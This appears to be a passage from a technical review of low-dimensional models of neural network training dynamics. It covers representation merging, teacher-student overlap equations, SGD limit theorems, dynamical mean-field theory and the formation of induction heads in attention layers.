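Strictly, the model predicts a single line, because every image also has partners with the same target in the other context. The network formed two separate lines at a gain of 0.5 and a single line only at 0.275. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to inputs from different contexts being further apart and so taking longer to merge. Under the two-example equations, the reason may be somewhat different. For a given initialization, A_high is on average proportional to the squared input distance. If A_high is negative, a larger input distance makes the pair merge faster. If A_high is positive, the pair stops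 at a squared distance of A_high, so the most distant inputs keep the largest gap, and smaller initial weights shrink that gap.

For MNIST, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with four hidden layers on the full training set and followed a randomly chosen 0 and a randomly chosen 1. After they fitted the two rates, the network's curves resembled the model's only qualitatively. They chose 0 and 1 because the digits look distinct, and they report that the match is slightly worse for more similar digits.

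The linear approximation was also tested on 1,000 random pairs of MNIST images. After 30 passes through the data, the linear term dominated the quadratic one for pairs with nearby representations, but less so for pairs further apart. This is a problem for the model because training pushes the representations of different digits apart.

In the broadest test, Van Rossem and Saxe trained 50 networks from small weights, averaged the final distances between the representations of the first 100 digits, and compared the averages with the end-state formula's predictions. The correlation was 0.703 over all pairs (about half the variance) and 0.512 excluding pairs that showed the same digit (about a quarter).

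Both figures include a correction, because predictions made pair by pair can contradict one another. For example, two images of a seven should merge, but the formula may still give them different distances from the same image of a three, which violates the triangle inequality. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore replaced the prediction for images i and j with a weighted sum over all pairs k and l, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The sum gives most weight to pairs in which k should lie close to i and l close to j.

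The higher correlation partly reflects the fact that any good classifier places images of the same digit close together. The lower correlation, 0.512, is harder to credit to the model. In the usual coding, each digit has its own output, so the targets for any two different digits are equally far apart. At small weights, the uncorrected prediction for two images of different digits is therefore proportional to the distance between the images. The 0.512 correlation may mostly show that the hidden layer preserves some of the geometry of the original images.

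Van Rossem and Saxe write that there is "no clear path" to extending the approach to larger data sets. They offer the model as evidence that gradient descent alone may account for some of the structure that networks learn, whatever their architecture. They don't present it as an accurate universal theory.

### Replacing pairs with modes

A linear network shows what the pairwise formula gets wrong. Suppose the inputs are red and blue squares and circles, with shape and colour as perpendicular input directions. Changing either one moves the input by a distance of 1. The target depends only on shape, and changing the shape moves it by 1 too. In a balanced two-layer linear network started from small weights, the product rule holds for each mode, and the squared distances along different modes add.

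| Pair | Input distance | Target distance | Final squared distance, pairwise formula | Final squared distance, linear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both columns use equal effective rates. The pairwise formula merges the two squares but puts them at different distances from the red circle, which is impossible. It multiplies the whole input distance by the whole target distance, even though colour contributes only to the input distance.

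Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a more general version of this four-class problem. They assume that swapping the two shapes or the two colours leaves all inner products between examples unchanged, for the inputs, the targets and the initial representations. They also assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. The representation then splits into five modes, including one for shape, one for colour and one for the interaction between them. The strength λ of each mode, which is a squared distance, follows its own equation:

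dλ/dt = 2γ λ λₓ λ_y / (1 + γλ)².

Here λₓ and λ_y are the strengths of the same mode in the inputs and the targets, and a penalty on large output weights sets γ. Late in training, λ grows in proportion to √(λₓλ_y), which is again an input distance times a target distance. The values of λ keep growing, but the ratios between them approach constants.

From these ratios, Yang and colleagues calculate whether the network represents "square rather than circle" in the same direction for red and blue objects. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which ends at

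(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, in the inputs or the targets. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, for example, the final cosine is 1/3. If the targets contain no interaction, it is 1 whatever the inputs look like.

This approach describes many examples without contradictions, but it is no longer meant to cover every architecture. Yang and colleagues extend it to infinitely wide nonlinear networks and find that those with the S-shaped erf activation function stay close to the linear theory, while ReLU networks depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. They say the theory is hard to extend to deep nonlinear networks.

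### Recurrent networks that learn parity

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) apply the two-example model to a task in which merging has a visible effect. In the streaming parity task, a recurrent network reads zeros and ones and must output 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. They trained a network with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols. The network also solved sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, although nothing in the training loss rewarded this.

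To see how, they converted the network into a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Each sequence's hidden vector counted as a state, and nearly identical vectors counted as the same state. During training, the automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for each sequence. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the loss fell at all sequence lengths together. The final automaton had many redundant states, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the equivalent two-state machine that solves the task.

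In the model, two states can merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation. All 103,460 merged pairs met this condition. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because any network that fits the training data would show much the same result. Two sequences with different parity require different outputs immediately, so a network that gave them the same hidden state would get one of them wrong.

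The merger condition also makes predictions about sequence length, the amount of data and the initial scale that are easier to disprove. Van Rossem and Saxe found merging only when the shorter sequence exceeded a threshold length, as the condition requires. Some eligible pairs above the threshold still did not merge, perhaps because they never came close enough to interact.

Accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary as the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights varied. More data and smaller initial weights both favoured generalization. Every network fitted its training set, including those that failed to generalize. Because the condition contains an unknown constant, C, it predicts the direction of these effects but not the location of the boundary.

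Two further checks support the proposed mechanism. The average distance between representations never fell during training, so the merging was not a side effect of the whole space shrinking. On average, the linear term in the output map also stayed larger than the quadratic term, and at least ten times larger for pairs that merged.

The three-variable model cannot produce the early tree phase, but the nine-variable version can if the two states have different effective learning rates. Van Rossem and Saxe expect the effective learning rate to grow with sequence length, since a longer sequence uses the recurrent weights more often. Consistent with this, pairs of sequences with very different lengths were more likely to separate before merging.

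The results were qualitatively similar with tanh units, on randomly generated automaton tasks with up to seven states, and with an artificial jump in the output function, although the jump made training noisier. These repetitions are stronger evidence for the merging mechanism than for the three equations, because none of them included a numerical comparison of predicted and measured curves.

### Transformers and architectural details

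Merging was much less clear in transformers, the attention-based networks behind large language models. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction with remainders and found no clear merging in its hidden representations. Its attention patterns did split and then merge, but the number of distinct states depended on a distance threshold chosen by hand. A much larger or smaller threshold gave either one state or the maximum number throughout training. A transformer also has no recurrent map that sends merged states back to earlier ones, so merging would not automatically produce a finite automaton.

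Small initial weights do not reliably lead to generalization in transformers either. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that nearly all networks with very large initial weights in both layers learned the algorithm that fails on longer lists, which agrees with the broad pattern in the parity experiments. But with very small initial weights, networks learned each algorithm about half the time, and at intermediate scales, which algorithm was more common changed unpredictably. The relative scale of the two layers also affected which algorithm a network learned.

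Architecture can matter even more among recurrent networks. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks that update their hidden state by reflecting it. Some of them also add the current input directly to the state. When trained on sequences of 32 symbols, the networks that added the input fitted the data but failed on longer sequences. Networks without this addition, with the same width, data and training budget, learned an exact automaton that worked on sequences of up to 512 symbols.

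The extra term did harm even when training began from an exact solution with that term set to zero. Gradient descent made the term grow, and the network could no longer handle longer sequences. In networks of the smallest sufficient width, setting the term back to zero after training restored exact generalization in 18 of 20 runs, so those 18 networks still contained the automaton. The merger condition absorbs all such differences into the constant C. It can be made to fit this result afterwards, but it can't predict that this term would determine whether the network generalizes.

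## High-dimensional data: equations for overlaps between weights

The two-example model has no clear extension to large data sets. An approach from statistical physics handles them by assuming that every training input is a fresh random draw from a known distribution. Averages over that distribution then replace individual examples. The reduced variables are overlaps, the inner products between weight vectors.

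### A student that learns from a teacher

In the teacher-student setting, a student network learns to reproduce targets supplied by a fixed teacher network. Researchers choose the teacher, so they can directly measure how close the student's weights are to a solution.

Suppose each input x has N independent components, all normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has K hidden units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_K, and the teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors b₁, …, b_M. Each network applies an activation function g to every hidden unit's total input and adds up the results, so the student computes g(w₁·x) + … + g(w_K·x). Training changes only the student's vectors, using one-pass (or online) stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example only once.

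The student's error on an input depends only on the K + M numbers wᵢ·x and bₙ·x. These are weighted sums of the same independent normal variables, so they have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. Their covariances determine this distribution completely, and the covariance of w·x and b·x is simply w·b. The average loss over all inputs is therefore a function of the overlaps

Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ, Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·bₙ and Tₙₘ = bₙ·bₘ.

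The T's are fixed, while the Q's and R's change during training.

Under gradient flow on the average loss, the overlaps form a closed system for every N. The entries of the mobility matrix are inner products of the overlaps' gradients. Each gradient is a combination of weight vectors, so these inner products are combinations of overlaps. The large-N limit matters only because real training uses one random example at a time.

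### Deriving the equations for one unit each

Take one student vector w and one teacher vector b of length 1. Write u = w·x and v = b·x for the two total inputs. With squared error ½(g(u) − g(v))² and step size η/N, one example changes w by (η/N)s x, where

s = g′(u)(g(v) − g(u)).

The inner product of this change with b gives the change in R, which is (η/N)s v. Expanding the square of the new w gives the change in Q:

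(2η/N)s u + (η²/N²)s²‖x‖².

The last term has an extra factor of the step size, but it is still of order 1/N like the others, because ‖x‖² is a sum of N squares and is close to N. Each example pushes w in a direction almost perpendicular to both w and b. A single push hardly affects R, but over N steps the perpendicular pushes add noticeably to the length of w.

Each step moves the overlaps by only about 1/N, so the randomness of the examples averages out long before the overlaps change much. Let α be the number of examples seen so far divided by N. As N goes to infinity, the overlaps follow

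dR/dα = η⟨s v⟩ and dQ/dα = 2η⟨s u⟩ + η²⟨s²⟩.

The angle brackets denote averages over u and v, which have variances Q and 1 and covariance R. The right-hand sides therefore depend only on Q and R, so the equations form a closed system.

For a linear unit, g(u) = u, the averages are easy:

dR/dα = η(1 − R) and dQ/dα = 2η(R − Q) + η²(1 − 2R + Q).

The average loss is E = ½(1 − 2R + Q), and combining the two equations gives dE/dα = −η(2 − η)E. Gradient flow on the average loss would give −2ηE. The difference, η²E, comes entirely from the perpendicular components of the weight updates. Learning is fastest at η = 1, and the loss grows when η is above 2.

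With the S-shaped function g(u) = erf(u/√2), the averages still have explicit formulas. For example,

dR/dα = (2η/π) × [(1 + Q − R²)/√(2 + 2Q − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q)] / (1 + Q).

At R = 0 the right-hand side is positive, so this student starts to turn towards the teacher immediately.

### Any number of units

The general system comes from Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. It has the same structure:

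dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨sᵢvₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨sᵢuₖ⟩ + η⟨sₖuᵢ⟩ + η²⟨sᵢsₖ⟩

Here sᵢ is the difference between the teacher's output and the student's output (teacher minus student), multiplied by g′(uᵢ). There are KM overlaps R and K(K+1)/2 distinct overlaps Q, so the model has KM + K(K+1)/2 variables, whatever the input dimension. With three units in each network and N = 10,000, 15 variables replace the student's 30,000 weights.

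More complicated tasks add more overlaps. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), for example, adds a second teacher for a second task, so the student's overlaps with that teacher become extra variables. Using overlaps no longer reduces the number of variables if the hidden layers grow along with the input. With K = M = N, there would be about 1.5N² overlaps but only N² weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies networks whose width grows in this way.

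Saad and Solla's derivation was heuristic. Goldt, Advani and colleagues proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) that, up to any fixed time α = T, the expected error in the overlaps is at most C(T)/√N, where C(T) can grow with T. The proof requires a bounded activation function with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Judged by eye, the loss in single training runs at N = 784 agreed very well with the equations.

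Goldt and colleagues also used the equations to predict something that gradient flow misses. They added noise of variance σ² to the teacher's outputs and gave the student L more units than the teacher. For erf units and small η, the final error is approximately

(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3).

Surplus student units have nothing to learn from the teacher but still pick up noise, so larger students end with larger errors. Single training runs confirmed this. In the gradient-flow limit η → 0, the predicted error is zero for students of every size. The increase in error with student size applies when only the first layer is trained. When both layers of erf networks were trained, the final error stayed constant or fell as the student grew.

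### A general limit theorem

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, give conditions under which other summary statistics close. Let Φ be the average loss, V the covariance matrix of the random gradient at given weights θ, and δ the step size (η/N above). For a fixed list of statistics u = (u₁, …, u_k) with derivative matrix J, they define the drift h and the volatility Σ as the high-dimensional limits

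hᵢ(u) = lim [−∇Φ·∇uᵢ + (δ/2) Σⱼₗ Vⱼₗ ∂²uᵢ/∂θⱼ∂θₗ]

Σ(u) = lim δ J V Jᵀ.

The statistics close if both limits exist and depend on the weights only through u. Under some regularity conditions, and with 1/δ training steps as the unit of time, the statistics then converge to the solution of

du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

The drift combines gradient flow on the average loss with a correction from the perpendicular pushes. The correction involves second derivatives, so it is zero for R, which is linear in the student's weights, but not for Q. It adds up noise from about N directions, so in the examples below it persists only if δ shrinks no faster than 1/N, the critical scaling. With smaller steps, the correction and the volatility both vanish and gradient flow is accurate, but the student needs many more than N examples per unit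 of time. With larger steps, there may be no limit.

In all the paper's examples, the volatility of the natural statistics is zero even at the critical scaling, which leaves an ordinary differential equation. One example is a matrix problem. Each data point is an N × N matrix a·bbᵀ plus independent standard normal noise in every entry, where b is an unknown unit vector and a is the signal strength. Training adjusts a vector w so that wwᵀ is close to the data. Let m = w·b, and let q be the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to b. With step size c/N, they obey

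dm/dt = 4m(a − m² − q) and dq/dt = −8(m² + q)(q − c).

Under gradient flow, c = 0, so the perpendicular part of w disappears. If m does not start at zero, w ends up pointing exactly along b or −b, however weak the signal is. With c = 1, q tends to 1 instead. In that case m² tends to a − 1 if the signal strength a is above 1, but m tends to 0 if a is below 1, and training does not find the direction of b. At a = 1.2, the final cosine between w and ±b is only 0.41.

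Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this in 1,500 dimensions for 15,000 steps. As predicted, m kept returning towards zero at a = 0.8 and moved away at a = 1.2. They compare the simulated paths with the predicted end points in plots but don't give a numerical error.

Even when the equations are deterministic, the outcome of training can depend on the random starting weights. In one example, the inputs form four clusters, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, and a neural network must separate the first two from the last two. With four hidden ReLU units, 22 statistics obey a closed set of equations. A good classifier needs a unit for each cluster. When the clusters are tight, each unit's starting position determines which cluster it moves towards, and all four are equally likely. The chance that four units cover all four clusters is therefore 4!/4⁴ = 3/32, and simulations with N = 500 matched this fraction.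 The remaining runs approach a bad classifier. The same calculation gives a success rate of 62% with 8 units and 99% with 20.

### Leaving a point where the equations stand still

For some tasks, zero overlap is a fixed point. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, study phase retrieval, in which the student and teacher each have one unit with g(u) = u². If the student's vector always has length 1 and the targets are noiseless, R is the only variable and

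dR/dα = 4η(1 − 6η)R(1 − R²).

The student's output is the same for w and −w, so at R = 0 nothing favours moving towards b over −b. Two random unit vectors in N dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√N, which tends to zero as N grows. In the limit N → ∞, the student therefore starts at the fixed point and never learns.

Real students do learn, because N is finite. Starting the equation at R = 1/√N gives a useful estimate of how long they take. R² reaches ½ at

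α = ln(N − 1) / (8η(1 − 6η)),

which is shortest at η = 1/12.

| Input dimension N | Starting overlap | Examples per dimension until R² = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 41 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00003 | 62 |

The total number of examples grows like N log N. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that adding units to the student reduces this number only by a constant factor.

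Both the starting overlap and the randomness of the examples move a run off the fixed point. The random examples make R fluctuate by about 1/√N. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, a stochastic equation for R reproduced the differences between runs, but the escape times were nearly the same as without noise. A calculation from the same equations suggests that the noise has little effect on escape time because R grows exponentially during the escape. At η = 1/12, the fluctuations contribute as much variance to R during the escape as the random start does, but doubling the variance shortens the escape by only about 2 examples per dimension, out of 24 at N = 3,000.

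Noise can matter more when the drift is weak. In the matrix problem with c = 1, Ben Arous and colleagues magnify the neighbourhood of m = 0 by tracking z = √N·m. From a random start of length about 1, z follows

dz = 4(a − 1)z dt + 2√2 dB.

For a below 1, the drift pulls z back toward zero and the noise keeps it fluctuating. At a = 0.8, z settles to a standard deviation of √5, so in 1,500 dimensions m fluctuates by about 0.06. For a above 1, the drift pushes z away from zero. At a = 1.2, the linearized equation without noise would take about 3.6 units of time to carry m from 1/√1,500 to its final value of 0.45. The noise raises the effective starting variance sixfold, which shortens that time by about 1.1 units.

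Escape can also require far more than N log N examples. If the data are arrays with three or more indices instead of matrices, the signal no longer produces a push away from m = 0 that is linear in m. The number of examples needed then grows as a power of N, unless the signal gets stronger with N.

With several units, a plateau can form away from zero overlap. In Saad and Solla's example with three student and three teacher units, all nine overlaps R first approach 0.26, so no student unit matches one teacher unit better than the others, and the error stays near 0.02. The differences between the overlaps then grow exponentially, with a time constant of about 21.7/η, until each student unit specializes in one teacher unit. Saad and Solla started the overlaps between different vectors at no more than 10⁻¹², which corresponds to an input dimension of about 10²⁴. Differences that small take roughly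 600/η units of α to reach order 1. Differences of 10⁻³, typical for an input dimension of a million, would take about 150/η. The length of the plateau therefore depends on N through the initial overlaps, even though N does not appear in the equations.

To compare the equations with a simulation, both must start from the same overlaps. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) started their equations from the initial overlaps of their simulated networks. With six student units, three teacher units and N = 10,000, the solution of the 39 equations closely matched the average of ten runs of a network with 60,000 weights. On the plateau each overlap grows independently, so the unit that happens to start closest to a teacher vector largely determines the escape time.

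### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The derivation used normal inputs only to make the units' total inputs normal. In high dimensions, the total inputs are often approximately normal even when the inputs are not, because w·x is a sum of many small terms and the central limit theorem applies. In *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) prove that the overlap equations remain the same for any inputs with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, including random signs ±1. The equations also hold for mixtures of several clusters with such noise. The theorem requires enough finite moments and a smooth loss, so it covers tanh, sigmoid and smoothed ReLU units, but not ReLU.

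The weights must also be spread out, meaning that no component of the teacher's vectors, the cluster centres or the student's starting vectors may be much larger than 1/√N. Most of the proof shows that training keeps the student's weights spread out. If w starts along a single coordinate, w·x is one input component, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply. For example, if the input components are random signs (±1), a student doing phase retrieval would output 1 on every input. Gheissari and Jagannath show that such a start can lead to different equations even when the initial overlaps are the same.

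Universality also fails near fixed points, even for well-spread weights. The central limit theorem has an error of about 1/√N when the inputs have a skewed distribution. This error is negligible while the overlaps are large. When the overlap R is near zero, however, it is also only about 1/√N, so the error adds a drift term to the stochastic equation. Gheissari and Jagannath prove this for a target that combines a quadratic and a cubic polynomial. The Gaussian theory can therefore predict the main part of a learning curve correctly but still be wrong about how a run leaves its starting plateau.

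The theorem relies on the components being independent within each cluster, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Goldt and colleagues simulated networks with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, but the inputs were Gaussian noise. The simulations' agreement with the equations is therefore not evidence that the equations are accurate for images.

### Reusing a finite data set

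Most networks see each training example many times, and the overlap equations don't allow for that. After one step on an example x, the student's total input on that same example changes from u to

u + (η/N)s‖x‖² ≈ u + ηs.

This shift is substantial. For a linear unit with η = 1, it changes u to almost exactly v, so the student now fits this example, although its average loss on fresh inputs has fallen by only about one part in N. The overlaps barely change. To predict what happens when the example comes up again, a model must include how the student responded to it earlier.

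Physicists recognized this difficulty early. In *Online learning from finite training sets in nonlinear networks*, Sollich and Barber derived equations for training with reused examples, but these equations are exact only for linear networks or infinite training sets. In *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, Coolen and Saad (2000) noted that the units' total inputs no longer have a normal distribution when the number of examples is proportional to N.

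Dynamical mean-field theory includes the missing history. It replaces the interacting weights or neurons with a single representative one, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains, that moves under random forces and a memory of its own past. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) has a relatively simple version, for networks in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. If w(t) is the effective weight on one input and w₀ its target value, the gradient acting on it has the form

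[w(t) − w₀] + noise(t) − ∫₀ᵗ G(t, s)[w(s) − w₀] ds.

The integral is the memory term. The response function G(t, s) measures how strongly the error at an earlier time s still affects training at time t. The noise is also correlated across time. G and these correlations are averages over the same random process that they help determine, so we have to solve for them together.

The resulting system is closed and does not grow with N, but its variables are functions of two times, so it no longer consists of a few differential equations. On a grid of 1,000 time points, a single symmetric correlation function has about half a million distinct values.

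Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, use this method to find when reusing training examples starts to matter. They study a network with m hidden units, trained on a number of examples proportional to mN, with noisy targets that depend on one direction of the input. When the output weights start small, the network first learns that direction, and its errors on training data and new data stay almost equal. Overfitting starts much later, at times of order m, so larger networks overfit later in this model. The training error then falls to zero, while the error on new data rises and the network loses the direction it had learned.

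These equations describe gradient flow and are exact only for a Gaussian approximation of the network's errors. They still matched stochastic gradient descent on real two-layer networks well, including in runs with 200 inputs.

*High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) analyzes stochastic gradient descent itself. In its equations, the representative example causes a sudden jump each time training draws it. As the number of examples per input dimension goes to infinity, the memory disappears and the equations reduce to Saad and Solla's.

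Reuse can also help a student leave zero overlap. Suppose the target is y = v³ − 3v, where v = b·x. The average of yv is zero, so the target has no linear correlation with the teacher's direction, but the average of y³v is 324, so the cube of the target does. With squared error, the first step on an example uses the target only linearly. On a second visit, the student's response already depends on the target through the first update, so the new update can include higher powers of y. Fan and Wang's analysis agrees with earlier findings that reuse makes some such targets learnable from a number of examples proportional to N. This mechanism does not help the student leave zero overlap in phase retrieval, because every function of v² is uncorrelated with v.

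Training on fresh examples doesn't guarantee a small closed system of equations. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (Urbani, 2026) studies networks that compute their output by running a high-dimensional dynamical system. The state of that system has its own memory, so its equations need correlation and response functions even though training never repeats an example. Some attention models also need infinitely many variables, for a different reason.

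## Attention layers: from three variables to infinitely many

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents the token at each position i by a vector xᵢ. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score xᵢᵀSxⱼ, where S is a learned matrix. The softmax function turns the scores of position i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to return a weighted average of the other positions' vectors. If all the scores are zero, this is a plain average.

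Two heads in successive layers can form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the first head marks "Lovelace" as the token after "Ada". At the second "Ada", the second head finds the token with that mark and predicts "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked this circuit to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up new patterns from its input without changing its weights.

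Three equations approximately describe how an induction head forms in one simplified transformer during training, but no fixed number of equations is enough to describe training in another class of attention models.

### Nineteen coordinates for an induction head

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study a task that calls for this circuit. Each sequence contains N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the network must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors with D components, new in every sequence, so the network cannot memorize the pairs. Each item also comes with a random position code. Its label has the same code with the two halves swapped, so the network can learn to match labels to items.

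The transformer has two attention layers with one head each and a final linear layer. It appends each head's output to the vector already at that position, rather than adding it as an ordinary transformer does, so original and retrieved information stay in separate parts of the vector. The network has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32.

Muşat and colleagues prove that training moves these weights in at most 19 directions, whatever D and N are. They assume that all weights start at zero and that every gradient step uses the exact average over the data distribution. They also assume that the data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all items and labels together, or all position codes, leaves the distribution unchanged.

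The proof relies on this symmetry. Let G be a block of the average gradient that links content (items and labels) to content. Rotating the content by an orthogonal matrix E changes G into EGEᵀ. The rotated data have the same distribution, so G = EGEᵀ for every E. If E flips the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in that row and column change sign, so they must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, it swaps the corresponding diagonal entries, so they must be equal. G is therefore a multiple of the identity, and a single number determines all D² entries.

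For position codes, E must also be compatible with the matrix M that swaps the two halves. Each block therefore has the form G = aI + bM and is determined by the two numbers a and b. Blocks that link content to position codes are zero. The argument also requires the current weights to have this structure. Zero weights have it, and each training step preserves it, so the 19 directions form an invariant set for any step size.

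Three of the 19 coordinates belong to the first layer and set how strongly a position attends to similar content, to the same position code and to the half-swapped code. Twelve belong to the second layer, where each position holds its own content and code as well as retrieved ones. Of these twelve coordinates, four are for comparing contents and eight are for comparing codes. The last four coordinates determine which of the available contents the network outputs.

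An induction head needs only one coordinate from each layer:

- α makes each label attend to its own item.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ outputs the label that the second head finds.

When Muşat and colleagues trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, these three coordinates became the largest, and the loss dropped as they grew. They repeated the training with only α, β and γ free to change. The curves were nearly the same, but the induction head emerged slightly earlier.

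The reduction from 19 dimensions to three was found in experiments and is not part of the theorem. The three directions alone do not form an invariant set, because at zero weights both heads return the same plain average, so the coordinate that outputs the first head's result initially grows as fast as γ. The restricted network may have learned slightly faster because it lacks this competing coordinate.

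### Three equations with a long plateau

To analyse the three-variable system, Muşat and colleagues use gradient flow and add more assumptions. All items, labels and position codes are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the final item always repeats the last pair's item, and no position attends to itself. Define

p = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2) and s = e^(βp).

Here p is the share of attention that the last label gives to its item, and s/(s + 2N − 1) is the share that the final item gives to the correct label. The loss is

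L = 1 − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)².

Muşat and colleagues prove that for large N, γ reaches ½ first, after a time proportional to N. Then β and finally α reach ½, both after times proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to emerge.

γ grows first because even untrained heads return an average that contains the correct label with weight 1/(2N), which makes γ grow at a rate of order 1/N. β initially grows more slowly, at a rate of order 1/N², because its growth also depends on the small amount of information about the item that the untrained first head has passed to the label. α does not grow until β has started to.

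The equations can be simplified further. Dividing the rate of α by the rate of β shows that

α + (e^α − 1)/(2N − 2) − ½β²

is a conserved quantity, equal to zero for this start. Two variables are therefore enough. For large N, α is close to ½β² during the plateau, and once γ is near 1,

dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2) / (2N²).

β therefore reaches ½ at a time of about 0.96N², and α at about 1.7N². But the loss stays near 1 − 1/(2N) until β increases sharply at about 2.5N². With 100 pairs, the loss remains near 0.995 for about 25,000 units of time, although β and α grow throughout. The paper defines the induction head as having emerged once all three variables exceed ½, which in this limit happens well before the loss falls.

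Muşat and colleagues confirmed the quadratic growth in simulations with D = 256. These simulations allowed only the three coordinates to change, so they test the analysis of the three-variable system but not the reduction to it.

A separate experiment trained a more standard attention-only transformer, with random starting weights, 2,048-dimensional embeddings and the AdamW optimizer. The trained weights had the same three dominant patterns, plus some noise. This suggests that the circuit's structure does not depend on the special architecture or on starting the weights at zero, but it does not show that training followed the same path.

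The isotropy assumption is harder to apply to language. Some tokens are far more common than others, and token vectors are related to meaning, so the data have preferred directions and the rotation argument fails.

### A loss with few variables

Attention can also have simple training dynamics if each head's matrix has low rank, meaning that it responds to only a few directions of the input. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), each head has a single vector and must find the one informative token in a sequence. Stochastic gradient descent can then be described by a closed system of equations for finitely many overlaps, as in the two-layer networks of the previous section. Two heads and two hidden directions give seven overlaps.

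*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) studies matrices whose rank grows with the embedding dimension d. In an attention-indexed model, the loss depends on the data only through a fixed number of scores xᵢᵀSxⱼ/√d. These models include attention-only transformers with several layers and heads, trained to imitate a teacher of the same kind.

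For Gaussian inputs, the scores become jointly normal as d grows, provided that no direction dominates. The average loss then depends only on

Tr(S)/√d, Tr(SS′ᵀ)/d and Tr(SS′)/d,

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S and S′ range over the student's and teacher's matrices. The number of these order parameters does not grow with d, although each matrix has d² entries.

If training adjusts S directly, the order parameters also form a closed system. But transformers build S from other matrices. Xu and colleagues consider tied attention, S = WWᵀ, and untied attention, S = UVᵀ, and the order parameters do not form a closed system in either case.

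### An endless chain of moments

A solvable example from the paper shows why. The student has S = WWᵀ, the teacher's matrix is c times the identity, and the loss is the squared difference between their scores, each measured from its average. Let mₖ = Tr(Sᵏ)/d, the average k-th power of the student's eigenvalues. The loss needs only the first two of these moments:

L = 2(m₂ − 2c·m₁ + c²).

In suitable time units, training S directly gives dS/dt = 4(cI − S), so dm₁/dt = 4(c − m₁) and dm₂/dt = 8(c·m₁ − m₂). These two equations are closed. Training W instead multiplies the velocity by S:

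dS/dt = 4S(cI − S).

That extra factor raises every power by one, so the chain begins

dm₁/dt = 4(c·m₁ − m₂)

dm₂/dt = 8(c·m₂ − m₃)

dm₃/dt = 12(c·m₃ − m₄)

and never ends. For other teachers, the moments include traces of mixed products of the student's and teacher's matrices, but each equation still involves longer products.

Two starts with c = 1 show how much the missing moments matter.

| | Start A | Start B |
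|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of S | half are 0, half are 1 | one fifth are 1.5, four fifths are 0.25 |
| m₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| m₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| m₃ | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Loss at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Loss at time 1 | 1 | 0.004 |

The loss formula gives the same value for these starts. But the zero eigenvalues in A never grow, so A stays where it is, while B learns the teacher's matrix almost perfectly.

A low-dimensional loss therefore does not imply low-dimensional training, because the mobility matrix can depend on further variables. The mobility matrix for m₁ and m₂, for example, contains m₃.

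Could a cleverer choice of variables close the system? Xu and colleagues prove that no fixed finite number can do so in general, provided that the variables' starting values depend continuously on the starting eigenvalue distribution. In their example, each eigenvalue follows its own S-shaped curve,

dλ/dt = 4λ(c − λ).

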